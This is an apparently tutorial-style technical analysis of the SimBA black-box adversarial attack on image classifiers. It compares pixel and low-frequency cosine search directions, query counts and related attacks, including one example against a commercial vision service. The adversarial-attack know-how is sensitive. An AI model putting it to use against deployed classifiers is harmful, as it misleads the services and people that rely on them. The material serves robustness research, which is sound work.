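A program can produce the same wave with the inverse transform by filling a 4 × 4 grid of coefficients with zeros, writing 0.2 at position (1, 1) and inverting. Fifteen of the sixteen terms in the sum are zero, leaving 0.2 times the table. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, gives the inverse in matrix form as TᵀBT, where the rows of T are the one-dimensional waves and B is the coefficient grid. When B has a single nonzero entry, this product reduces to one row of T multiplied by another.

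For a colour picture, the transform works on each channel separately, so each step adds a wave to only one channel. If the program adds the wave above to the green channel, the picture becomes slightly greener in the top-left and bottom-right corners and slightly less green in the other two. The corner values change by 0.085 and the four central ones by 0.015. With three channels and d² waves in each, the full DCT basis has the same number of vectors as the pixel basis.

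### What "the first 1/8th" means

SimBA-DCT starts with only the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis, a frequency ratio r of 1/8. For a 224 × 224-pixel picture, j₁ and j₂ each run from 0 to 27, so each of the three channels contributes 28 × 28 = 784 waves, for a total of 2,352. This is r², or 1/64, of the 150,528 directions. Guo and colleagues write that they "keep the first 1/8th of all frequencies", which could be misread as an eighth of all directions, or 18,816. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* defines the ratio per axis and lists the same 2,352 dimensions for r = 1/8. The settings that Andriushchenko and colleagues used when they ran the SimBA code confirm this reading: 28 frequencies per axis for ResNet-50, and 38 for Inception v3, whose pictures are 299 pixels wide.

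The finest wave in this first block has 27 half-waves across the picture, so its pattern repeats about every 17 pixels.

If SimBA-DCT tries all 2,352 directions without changing the label, it extends the block of frequencies by 1/32 of each axis, or 7 frequencies for a 224-pixel picture. The block grows from 28 × 28 to 35 × 35, which adds 1,323 directions over the three channels, each finer than anything in the old block along at least one axis. The next extension, to 42 × 42, adds 1,617. The limit of 10,000 directions for untargeted runs lets the block grow to slightly more than a quarter of each axis, and the limit of 30,000 for targeted runs to slightly less than half. SimBA-DCT therefore never tries the finest waves on pictures of this size.

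With ε = 0.2, the bound ε√T limits perturbations from the first block to a length of

0.2 × √2,352 ≈ 9.7

The ceiling rises to 12.1 after the first extension. Most untargeted attacks end far below either ceiling. Their perturbations against ResNet-50 had a mean norm of 3.06, which corresponds to about 234 kept steps, or a tenth of the directions in the first block.

### Specks and waves

A step has the same L2 norm in both bases but very different effects on the picture. For a 224 × 224 picture and ε = 0.2:

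| One step | Pixel basis | DCT basis, first block |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values changed (L0) | 1 | 50,176 |
| L2 norm | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Largest single change (L-infinity) | 0.2 | at most 0.0018 |

A full run of the pixel version leaves specks in the picture. Its mean norm of 3.98 corresponds to about 400 changed colour values, in fewer than 1% of the pixels, each shifted by a fifth of the full range. Guo and colleagues call these changes "sparse but sharp" and describe the pixel version as an L0 attack, one that aims to change as few pixels as possible. That description is loose, because SimBA never counts the changed pixels or tries to reduce their number, which stays low only because each kept step adds at most one.

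SimBA-DCT's perturbation is sparse in a different sense, since it uses few waves but each one covers the whole picture. A perturbation with a norm of 3.06 spread over 150,528 values typically changes each value by about 0.008. One SimBA-DCT attack needed only 36 queries. The first was on the unaltered picture, so the attack kept at most 35 steps and its perturbation had a norm of at most 1.18. Guo and colleagues judged both kinds of perturbation imperceptible in their sample pictures.

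Cosine steps can be too faint to register in an ordinary image file, which stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, spaced 1/255 apart. A pixel step of 0.2 is 51 levels, while a single cosine step of the same size changes every value by less than half a level. If the attacker has to round every trial picture to whole levels before submitting it, the rounding erases each cosine step, the score stays the same, and SimBA rejects every direction. ε has to be just above 0.22 before even the peaks of the waves change any rounded value. Experiments that feed unrounded numbers into a network avoid the problem.

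### Why not some other basis?

SimBA can in principle use any orthonormal basis, and Guo and colleagues expected that a better choice could save many queries. Pixel and cosine directions take almost no memory, because a formula can generate each one from three whole numbers. An arbitrary basis has no such formula, so its vectors are harder to generate.

The standard way to build a set of random orthogonal directions is the Gram–Schmidt process. It takes a random vector, subtracts the part that lies along each earlier vector, and rescales what is left to length one. The program therefore has to keep all the earlier vectors in memory. At four bytes per number, one vector for a 224 × 224 colour picture takes 0.6 megabytes. The 10,000 directions of a long untargeted run take 6 gigabytes, the 30,000 of a targeted run take 18, and a complete basis takes about 91. Guo and colleagues ruled out the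 method because of this growth in memory, though it would be feasible, if inconvenient, for short runs on a large graphics processor.

An attacker could also skip the subtraction. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical dot product of about 1/388, so the norm would still grow roughly as ε√K after K kept steps. But choosing directions at random makes no use of what is known about pictures and classifiers. Low-frequency waves are partly based on this knowledge, and later attacks went further by learning their directions from data.

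### The two bases on ResNet-50

Guo and colleagues found that a positive or negative step (or both) lowered the true-class score for 98% of the low-frequency cosine directions, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. The score also fell more steeply on average along the cosine directions. SimBA-DCT therefore wastes fewer queries on directions that don't lower the score, and gains more from a typical step.

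Full attacks were then run on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Each targeted attack tried to make the model predict a wrong label chosen at random.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Basis | Median queries | Mean queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Pixel | 944 | 1,665 | 98.6% |
| Untargeted | DCT | 582 | 1,283 | 97.8% |
| Targeted | Pixel | 7,038 | 7,899 | 100% |
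| Targeted | DCT | 4,854 | 8,824 | 96.5% |

In untargeted attacks, cosine directions cut the median number of queries by 38%, from 944 to 582. The larger share of useful directions accounts for some of this, though probably not all. If both bases use about 1.5 queries per direction and each kept step has the same effect, raising that share from 73% to 98% would reduce the median to about 703. The rest of the reduction presumably comes from the steeper fall in the correct class's probability per step. This division is rough because Guo and colleagues' percentages describe single steps, and the share of useful directions may change during a run.

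At 1.5 queries per direction, a median untargeted run with cosine directions tries about 390 of them, a sixth of the first block. Most of these runs end before the schedule adds higher-frequency directions.

The pixel version succeeds more often in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones, even though untargeted attacks are easier. This is probably because targeted runs could try three times as many directions.

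### Why the targeted mean favours pixels

In targeted attacks, cosine directions need 31% fewer queries than pixel directions by the median but 12% more by the mean. The length of the longest runs affects the mean, which counts every query, but not the median, which is the length of the middle run when all runs are ordered by length.

An invented example with five pictures shows the same pattern. Suppose the pixel version needs 6,000, 7,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 11,000 queries, and SimBA-DCT needs 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 26,000 on the same pictures in the same order. SimBA-DCT needs fewer queries on four of the five pictures and has the lower median, 5,000 against 7,000. But the picture that takes 26,000 queries raises its mean to 8,800, above the pixel version's 7,800.

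The real distributions are skewed in this way, so Guo and colleagues regarded the median as more representative. Their text reports that SimBA-DCT had still failed on about 2.5% of the pictures after 60,000 queries, but the success rate in their table implies a failure rate of 3.5%. Trying 30,000 directions takes 60,000 queries if each direction needs two.

It is unclear how much the failed runs contribute to the mean. Guo and colleagues describe it as the average number of queries until success, which suggests that they left failures out. If so, slow successes alone caused the reversal. If they instead counted each failure as 60,000 queries, the 3.5% of runs that failed account for about 2,100 of the 8,824 queries. The mean over the successful runs would then be about 7,000, lower than the pixel version's 7,899, and failures alone would explain the reversal.

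Guo and colleagues suggest that some pictures resist the attack because the low-frequency waves may not contain a suitable perturbation for every picture. A white-box experiment in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* gives this some support. They restricted Carlini and Wagner's attack to low frequencies, and it still succeeded on every picture at r = 1/8, but on only 95.5% at r = 1/16 and 56% at r = 1/32. A small enough block therefore does exclude solutions. The result at r = 1/8 suggests that SimBA-DCT's first block is usually large enough, at least for an attacker who has gradients and will accept any wrong label. This may not carry over to SimBA, which has no gradients, or to attacks that aim for a chosen label, which is harder to reach.

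SimBA never repeats a direction, which probably slows long SimBA-DCT runs further. The first block holds 2,352 directions, enough for roughly 3,500 queries. The median targeted run takes 4,854 queries, so more than half of all targeted runs use up the coarse waves in that block and move on to finer ones, which are probably less effective. A pixel run of median length tries only about 3% of its directions, and the untried ones are on average no worse than those it has used, so it continues at much the same pace.

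The better basis depends on what the attacker needs. If the attacker has 5,000 queries per picture and can give up on difficult ones, cosine directions produce the chosen label for more than half the pictures, while pixel directions do so for fewer than half. An attacker who has to succeed on one particular picture may do better with pixel directions, or could start with cosine directions and switch if the attack takes too long. Cosine directions also keep the perturbation smaller, with a mean norm of 7.04 in targeted attacks, compared with 9.53 for pixel directions.

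Another option is to choose the frequency range separately for each picture. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, the SimBA paper, calls this promising but does not try it with SimBA. The label-only attack in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo et al.) had already used Hyperband, a selection procedure that starts runs at r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 and repeatedly drops the least successful half. SimBA-DCT uses the same schedule for every picture, so it needs no queries for such a trial.

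### Small pictures

CIFAR-10 is a collection of photographs in ten categories. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels and so has 3,072 colour values. Guo and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 of these pictures, using a ResNet-50 trained on the collection and without changing SimBA's settings. Both versions succeeded every time. The pixel version took 322 queries on average and SimBA-DCT took 353, with medians of 297 and 312. The mean norms were also close, at 2.04 for the pixel version and 2.21 for SimBA-DCT.

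The differences are small and give only weak evidence that cosine directions are worse on such pictures, but they do show that the large saving in median queries has gone. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of dimensions, and the first-order formula for random steps, 0.80√(T/n), supports their explanation. By that formula, the fraction of the perturbation's length that points against the gradient after a hundred pixel steps is 0.14 on a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.02 on an ImageNet picture. Because this fraction is already seven times larger on CIFAR-10, a well-chosen set of directions has less room to improve on random pixel steps.

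The low-frequency block also becomes very small. If the 1/8 rule carried over unchanged, the block had 4 frequencies per axis and 48 directions in all, which limited the norm of a perturbation within it to about 1.4. The mean perturbation had a larger norm, so the typical run must have tried every direction in the block early and used most of its queries on higher frequencies.

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests differed in more than image size. CIFAR-10 has 10 labels where ImageNet has 1,000, and the network was trained differently. A cleaner test would shrink the ImageNet pictures step by step and keep the labels the same. Another result also hints that small pictures suit the pixel version. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, in grey pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. They searched over SimBA's settings and chose pixel directions with a step size of 0.5. That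 classifier had been specially trained to resist attacks, though, so image size may not be the only reason pixel directions were chosen.

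## Why do low-frequency directions need fewer queries?

On ImageNet pictures, the true-class score changes faster along a typical low-frequency wave than along a typical pixel direction. Each kept step therefore lowers the score by more, so the attack needs fewer steps. The size of this difference depends on how much of the classifier's gradient lies at low frequencies, which varies with the pictures, the network and its training.

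### The gradient's share

As before, g is the gradient of the true-class score, n is the number of colour values in the picture, and the slope along a direction is g's coefficient for that direction. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, prove that the DCT of g gives the slopes along all the cosine directions. Changing between orthonormal bases preserves the gradient's length, so the squares of the n slopes add up to ‖g‖₂² in both the pixel basis and the DCT basis.

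The typical (root-mean-square) slope along a pixel direction is therefore ‖g‖₂/√n. Now take a block of m cosine directions that holds a share s of the gradient's squared length. The squares of its m slopes add up to s‖g‖₂², so the typical slope in the block is ‖g‖₂√(s/m). Dividing this by the pixel slope gives

√(s·n/m)

SimBA-DCT's first block, with r = 1/8, has 2,352 of the 150,528 directions, so n/m is 64 and the ratio is 8√s. The block is therefore better than the pixel basis when s exceeds 1/64, or about 1.6%. A random set of 2,352 perpendicular directions would hold 1/64 of the squared length on average, so it would be no better than the pixel basis.

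| Share s of the gradient in the block | Typical slope, relative to a pixel direction | Shortest possible perturbation, relative to an unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 4.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 1.6 |

The last column shows the disadvantage of restricting the attack to the block. An attacker confined to the block can use only the part of the gradient inside it, so even the best perturbation has to be 1/√s times as long as it would be without the restriction. This seldom matters for SimBA, whose perturbations are already many times longer than the shortest possible one. If s is 4.5%, the pixel version would have to keep about 6,800 steps before its perturbation pointed as directly against the gradient as one that used the whole block.

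If the slope is 1.7 times as steep, the number of kept steps needed to lower the score by a given amount falls by a factor of 1.7, and the perturbation's norm falls by a factor of the square root of 1.7. Both signs raise the score only when the effect of the curve's bend is larger than that of its slope, which happens less often when the slope is steeper. This may partly explain why 98% of low-frequency directions had a sign that lowered the score, compared with 73% of pixel directions.

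The calculation assumes that the gradient stays constant during the attack and that the slopes vary around their typical size in much the same way in both bases. It also uses a single value of s, although s varies from picture to picture. If the block holds only 1% of the gradient for some picture, its waves are only 0.8 times as steep as pixel directions. Such pictures could account for some of the very long runs and failures of SimBA-DCT.

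### Random noise and white-box attacks

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, the 2018 paper that preceded SimBA, Guo and colleagues added random noise to 1,000 random ImageNet pictures and checked how often ResNet-50 changed its answer. The noise had a fixed length and was drawn only from the frequencies below a chosen ratio r. Longer noise fooled the network more often at every r. Measured by the area under the success curve for lengths up to 20, noise confined to about r = 1/8 was the most effective at fooling the network, and noise spread over all frequencies was the least effective.

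This test resembles SimBA's blind search because the noise doesn't use the gradient. To first order, random noise of a given length in a block changes the score in proportion to √(s/m), so the best block has the largest share of the gradient per direction. If that share fell steadily from the lowest frequency upwards, the smallest block would be best. An optimum near 1/8 therefore suggests that the very lowest frequencies affect the score less than those slightly above them. This inference is rough because noise of length 20 goes well beyond the region where the gradient is constant.

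In the same paper, Guo and colleagues also confined Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack to low frequencies. Their results show how the restriction affects the size of the perturbation. They give sizes as mean squared errors, which the last column below converts to L2 norms for a picture with 150,528 colour values.

| Frequencies allowed | Directions | Success rate | Mean squared error | Equivalent L2 norm |
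|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 |
| r = 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 |
| r = 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 |
| r = 1/32 | 147 | 56% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 |

At r = 1/8 the attacker excludes 63 of every 64 directions, and the perturbation becomes only about 1.6 times as long. Below r = 1/8, success drops and the perturbation grows. The error at r = 1/32 is slightly lower than at r = 1/16, possibly because the average covers only the easier pictures on which the attack still worked.

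### How much of the gradient is in the block?

If the decision boundary were flat, the shortest perturbation in the block would be 1/√s times as long as the shortest unrestricted one, and the white-box results would put s at 2.78/6.94, or 40%. But the white-box perturbations were probably not the shortest possible. Their mean norm of 3.2 is about the same as the 3.06 for SimBA-DCT on the same kind of network, although an attack that uses gradients should need a much smaller perturbation. The white-box runs may have gone some way past the boundary, so the 40% is doubtful.

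In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) found by measurement that a larger subspace, with a sixteenth of all dimensions, could capture half the gradient's length, which is a quarter of its squared length. The typical slope along a direction in that subspace is therefore √(0.25 × 16) = 2 times the slope along a pixel direction. This figure may not hold exactly for ResNet-50, because they attacked the smaller ResNet-18.

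SimBA's own results suggest a lower share. The mean norms correspond to about 400 kept steps for the pixel version and 234 for SimBA-DCT, a ratio of 1.7. Setting 8√s equal to 1.7 gives an s of about 4.5%. This estimate combines the effects of any change in the gradient into one number, but it is calculated from the results of the attack whose savings it is meant to explain. All three figures are above the threshold for their block size, so low frequencies should help, but the figures imply widely different savings.

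### Two other attacks at low frequencies

Guo and colleagues also restricted the random noise in two existing black-box attacks to low frequencies. Against ResNet-50, the median query count for the label-only Boundary Attack fell from 4,020 to 1,128. An attack counted as successful once the mean squared error was below 0.001, equivalent to an L2 norm of 12.27. For the targeted version of the QL attack, which estimates the gradient by evolution strategies, the median fell from 22,389 to 12,444, and the success rate within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7% to 98.6%.

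The 3.6-fold drop in the Boundary Attack's median queries overstates the effect of frequency. The original version uses two queries per iteration, one after adding noise and one after moving towards the original picture. In the low-frequency version, Guo and colleagues fixed the size of the noise step, which removed one of the two queries. They also chose r separately for each picture. Counted in iterations, the median fell from about 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8. The gap was larger for smaller perturbations. To bring the average norm down to 6.98, the original needed 14,217 queries on average and the low-frequency version 2,926, a factor of about 2.4 in iterations.

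The evolution-strategies runs used r = 1/2 for every picture, which keeps a quarter of the dimensions, so n/m = 4. Since s cannot exceed 1, √(s·n/m) cannot exceed 2, and the observed saving of 1.8 is just below that limit. The limit applies only loosely because this attack capped the largest change to any colour value rather than the L2 norm.

When Guo and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack at several fixed values of r, the runs with more frequencies improved quickly for the first 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while the runs with fewer frequencies were slower but eventually found smaller perturbations. We would expect the reverse from the gradient-share argument, with a small block helping early and becoming a limitation later. But that argument is about small steps around the original picture, so it may not describe the early progress of the Boundary Attack, which starts far from the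 original and works inwards.

The low-frequency Boundary Attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. In the example Guo and colleagues show, it changed the top label for a photograph from "dog breed" to "close-up", and the perturbation was already fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The version with ordinary noise had not found a small enough change after 8,000 queries.

### Fewer dimensions or lower frequencies?

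A low-frequency block is also a smaller space to search, and its size alone might explain the saving in queries. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated the effect of frequency from that of size by comparing four ways to keep the same number of frequencies: the lowest, the highest, a middle band and a random selection. They used a gradient attack on 1,000 images of 299 × 299 pixels, with blocks from 256 × 256 frequencies down to 32 × 32.

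The low-frequency selection beat the other three in every setting. All four searched spaces of the same size, so smaller dimension cannot explain the difference. The gradient-share formula also implies that smaller dimension alone does not help, because a random selection holds a gradient share of about m/n, which makes the slope ratio 1.

But on NASNet, an undefended network, restricting the attack to low frequencies made it less effective. The restriction also did not improve transfer from one undefended network to another. These results are compatible with SimBA's, which also come from an undefended network, because SimBA doesn't have access to the gradient. An attacker with the gradient already knows which direction lowers the score fastest, and a restriction removes part of that direction. SimBA has to use queries to test each direction, so it gains from trying only directions that are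 steeper on average, even if the best perturbation lies partly outside the block.

Sharma and colleagues did not run query attacks, and they limited the largest change to any colour value instead of the L2 norm. Their experiment rules out dimension as a general explanation, but it does not measure how many queries SimBA would save with each set of directions. Running SimBA on equal-sized sets of low-frequency, middle-frequency, high-frequency and randomly chosen cosine directions would measure that.

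Smooth perturbations that aren't built from cosine waves also have this advantage. Sharma and colleagues got similar results by blurring the perturbation, or by shrinking it and enlarging it again.

### Image content and classifier sensitivity

Guo and colleagues chose low frequencies because these carry most of the recognisable content of a photograph, so a network trained on photographs should respond mainly to them. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) provide some support for this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies from the pictures than when they removed high ones. ImageNet networks still exceeded 30% accuracy on pictures blurred into simple globs of colour.

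Classifiers can also use high frequencies. In the same experiments, networks trained and tested on images containing only high frequencies reached about 50% accuracy, although a person could barely see anything in those images. A network that uses such faint patterns can be sensitive to small changes in them.

A network can be most sensitive to frequencies other than those that dominate its training images, as CIFAR-10 shows. Yin and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 photographs, like natural images in general, are concentrated at low frequencies. But Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that the gradients of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network lean towards high frequencies. On ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from it, they lean towards low and middle ones. Krishnamachari and colleagues also found CIFAR-10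 networks most sensitive to high frequencies.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports a milder version of the contrast, with CIFAR-10 networks vulnerable to both low and high frequencies and Tiny ImageNet networks mainly to low ones. Either version fits SimBA's results, in which cosine directions saved many queries on ImageNet but none on CIFAR-10. The attack depends on which frequencies the classifier is sensitive to, and the content of the images indicates this only indirectly.

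These measurements also add to Guo and colleagues' explanation that CIFAR-10 pictures have fewer dimensions. The slope ratio at r = 1/8 is 8√s for a picture of any size, so a smaller s makes waves less steep relative to pixels, but fewer dimensions alone do not. Maiya and colleagues tested the effect of size by training networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures, and the gradients behaved much as before. Size still matters because SimBA-DCT soon uses up its small first block on a CIFAR-10 picture.

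Maiya and colleagues sorted frequencies into the 64 bands that JPEG uses for blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. On an ImageNet picture, SimBA-DCT's entire first block corresponds roughly to the lowest of these bands. Their results therefore show whether the gradient is weighted toward low or high frequencies, but they are too coarse to show which waves within SimBA-DCT's block are most useful.

### Why waves affect convolutional networks

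In theory, waves of any frequency might be more effective than pixels against a convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole picture. If the input is a regular wave, the output is a wave of the same frequency, only stronger or weaker. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, prove that for a stack of such layers without nonlinear steps, a single wave can always produce the largest change in the output. Their proof uses the Fourier basis, which is closely related to the DCT basis, and assumes that the picture wraps around at its edges.

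A single changed pixel contains all frequencies in equal amounts. The network's layers amplify some of these frequencies more than others, so the pixel gets only average amplification. An attacker who chooses waves can concentrate on the frequencies that the network amplifies most. Because the filters are small, they amplify neighbouring frequencies by similar amounts, so useful waves tend to occur in groups.

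Real networks have nonlinear steps, so Tsuzuku and Sato checked the idea by experiment. They added one fixed wave to all test pictures, changing each colour value by at most 20/255. The wave changed the answers of four ImageNet networks on 62% to 76% of pictures, compared with 15% to 20% for random noise under the same limit. Changing a single pixel by the full range had almost no effect, but random noise is a fairer comparison because the wave has an L2 norm of about 21 and the pixel change at most 1.7.

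A multilayer perceptron, a network without convolutional layers, had no particularly sensitive frequencies in most tests on several sets of small pictures. This supports the view that the effect comes partly from the architecture.

### The most sensitive frequency and the best block

Studies of frequency and robustness often appear to disagree, and *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) calls some of their findings contradictory. Tsuzuku and Sato found ImageNet networks most sensitive to middle frequencies, and Krishnamachari and colleagues found that these networks respond to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Yin and colleagues found a normally trained ResNet-50 highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. If these findings are right, it seems odd that SimBA does well with the lowest eighth of frequencies.

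Part of the answer is that "lowest" covers different ranges in Yin and colleagues' map and in SimBA-DCT. Their ImageNet map covers frequencies up to 31 full waves across the picture, only about the lowest quarter of the range. SimBA-DCT's first block goes up to 13.5 full waves, so it contains the insensitive centre of their map but also many of the more sensitive frequencies around it. This agrees with the random-noise test, where the best block was not the smallest.

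SimBA tries one direction at a time, so the sensitivity of each direction matters, not the total for a group. Krishnamachari and colleagues group frequencies into rings around zero and report each ring's share of the gradient's squared length. Outer rings contain more frequencies. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the ring at 14 full waves has about 88 of them and the ring at 56 has about 352. If the outer ring holds twice as much of the squared length in total, each of its frequencies holds only half as much on average. Their graphs peak at middle frequencies, but the individual slopes could still be steeper at lower ones.

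SimBA also needs many good directions, because it uses each wave only once, with a step of 0.2, and a typical untargeted run keeps a few hundred steps. Yin and colleagues' single waves had a norm of 15.7, almost 80 times as large as one SimBA step. The best wave in their map is of little use to SimBA unless hundreds of other waves are nearly as good. An attacker who knew a network's sensitive range could leave out the lowest frequencies and draw from a band around the most sensitive frequencies, but finding that range would take queries or a surrogate model.

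Low-frequency changes may also be easier to see. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, reports evidence that people are generally more sensitive to low-frequency changes than to high-frequency ones. Sharma and colleagues found that their low-frequency perturbations were visible at a limit of 16/255 per colour value, while perturbations not restricted to low frequencies were imperceptible at the same limit. SimBA-DCT typically changes each value by about 2/255, so its perturbations can still be hard to see. But a low-frequency perturbation and a pixel perturbation with the same L2 norm may not be equally visible.

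### Transformers and adversarially trained networks

Most of this evidence concerns convolutional networks with ordinary training. Krishnamachari and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches and relates them to one another, and found it sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Inception v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, while ResNet-18 and two other networks were sensitive across the spectrum, though less so to high frequencies.

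A low-frequency block probably holds a smaller share of the gradient in the transformer than in ResNet-50, so SimBA-DCT should save fewer queries on the transformer, and perhaps none. It should do better on Inception v3. These predictions come from the gradients of unperturbed images, and an actual attack could turn out differently.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust, tends to leave the network vulnerable to low-frequency changes. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on every dataset and architecture they tested. In Yin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training made a network much more robust to high-frequency changes but less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. *It Is All About Data* describes the same trade-off.

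Maiya and colleagues argue that this shift is largely specific to CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the gradients are already weighted towards low and middle frequencies before adversarial training. The training concentrates them further and improves robustness across the whole spectrum. Either way, low-frequency directions should have a larger advantage over pixel directions on an adversarially trained network. That network may still be harder to attack than an undefended one, because the ratio only compares two sets of directions on the same network, and adversarial training can make all the slopes smaller.

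Sharma and colleagues' results partly agree. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, restricting their attack to low frequencies improved it when it had only one iteration, and also in targeted attacks with ten. The restriction did not help untargeted attacks with ten iterations, which already succeeded consistently without it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had removed much of the network's weakness at other frequencies but little of it at low ones.

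Restricting the attack to low frequencies made it less successful on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its success rate fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 37.0% with 8 per axis and 26.5% with 4 per axis (r = 1/8). The network misclassified 12.9% of pictures without any attack, so after subtracting those errors, the narrowest block retained only about a third of the attack's effect. Sharma and colleagues conclude that such small pictures lack a rich enough range of frequencies. However, their attack used the gradient, so the result shows that the block excludes effective perturbations, but not whether a search without the gradient would need fewer queries inside it.

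### Low frequencies in later attacks

Label-only attacks benefit from the same effect. QEBA, the attack by Li and colleagues, works at the decision boundary, where a small random change pushes the picture to one side or the other. It tries 100 such changes, adds up those that give the wanted label, and subtracts the rest to estimate the gradient. It draws the changes from a small subspace instead of the whole image space.

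Li and colleagues prove how accurate this estimate is. In the notation used above, with B random changes that are perpendicular to one another, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient approaches

c·√(s·B/m)

as the changes become very small, where c lies between 0.64 and 1. Without the restriction it is c·√(B/n). The improvement is again √(s·n/m), the same ratio as for SimBA's slopes. With 100 changes, the cosine is about 0.02 in the full space and about 0.04 in a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions and a quarter of the gradient's squared length. (Li and colleagues give the second figure as around 0.06, slightly more than their own formula allows.)

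In targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures, they compared the low-frequency version with HopSkipJump, the label-only attack on which QEBA builds. The table shows how often each reached a mean squared error of 0.001:

| Queries | HopSkipJump | QEBA, low frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 76% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 96% |

The advantage is largest when few queries are allowed, as expected from the gradient-share argument. Each of the 50 pairs accounts for two percentage points, so the early gaps are more convincing than the last one. A version that drew coarse random patterns and enlarged them smoothly did about as well, which again suggests that smoothness matters more than the exact choice of waves.

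Attack designers still use the low-frequency subspace. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) samples its random changes from low-frequency cosine waves. Like QEBA, it keeps a quarter of the frequencies along each axis, or a sixteenth of all dimensions. The attack uses confidence scores, but its method of searching along the decision boundary comes from a label-only attack. Unlike SimBA, it combines many random waves into each gradient estimate, weighting them by how much they change the scores.

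## How did SimBA compare with other attacks in its first tests?

In its first tests on ImageNet pictures, SimBA needed fewer queries on average than every attack Guo and colleagues compared it with, and it made smaller changes to the pictures. The size of this advantage is less certain, because the other attacks ran under different rules and some of their figures came from other researchers' experiments.

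### The 2019 design

SimBA's figures come from the same ResNet-50 runs that compared pixel and cosine directions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. These runs used a step size of 0.2 and a limit of 10,000 directions for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones. Guo and colleagues left out pictures the network already misclassified, since those would count as successes without any attack. They set no cap on the norm of SimBA's perturbation, so it could keep growing until the attack succeeded or the run reached its limit.

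Guo and colleagues compared the attacks by success rate, mean number of queries and mean L2 norm of the changes to the pictures. An attack can do better on one measure by doing worse on another, such as using fewer queries by stopping early on difficult pictures or making larger changes. To keep the comparison fair, they tried to make their own attacks succeed on nearly every picture.

| Untargeted attack | What it sees | Mean queries | Mean L2 norm | Success rate | Origin of the figures |
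|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% | Copied |
| Opt-attack | Label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% | Copied |
| Low-frequency Boundary Attack | Label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% | New run |
| QL attack | Scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% | New run |
| Bandits-TD | Scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% | New run |
| SimBA | Scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% | New run |
| SimBA-DCT | Scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% | New run |

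The SimBA paper gives SimBA-DCT's mean number of queries as 1,232 in the text and 1,283 in the table. The difference is too small to affect any of the comparisons.

### The score-based rivals

Bandits-TD came closest, but on average SimBA needed about a third as many queries and SimBA-DCT about a quarter. Bandits-TD works within a cap on the perturbation's norm, here evidently 5, and its mean norm of 5.00 implies that practically every run reached the cap. That mean therefore doesn't show how small a change the attack could have found. The cap also affects the success rates, because a picture that needed a perturbation of norm 6 could count as a success for SimBA but not for Bandits-TD. Guo and colleagues do not report how many SimBA runs ended above 5.

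The mean of 5,251 queries also looks too high for Bandits-TD's successful runs. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) reports a test of the same attack on ResNet-50 with a cap of 5. The attack fooled the network on 74.7% of 1,000 pictures within 2,000 queries, and its successful runs took 621 queries on average. For the successes in the 2019 test to average 5,251, the few extra pictures that brought the rate up to 80.5% would have needed about 65,000 queries each. More likely, the 2019 mean includes failed runs, counted at their query limit. If so, much of SimBA's three- to fourfold advantage comes from the pictures on which Bandits-TD failed. This check is rough because the two tests used different samples of pictures and may have used different settings.

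The QL attack's result is also odd because it succeeded less often and used more queries in the untargeted test than in the targeted one, which is the harder task. In the targeted test, it reached a 98.7% success rate with a mean of 20,614 queries. An attacker who wanted any wrong label could have picked one at random, run the targeted version, and done better on both measures, though with a larger mean norm of 11.39.

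Ilyas and colleagues designed the QL attack for targeted use, and Guo and colleagues ran it with its default settings, which may not suit untargeted attacks. In the table, SimBA's untargeted attack used about a seventeenth as many queries as QL's untargeted attack. It still used only about a twelfth as many as QL's targeted attack.

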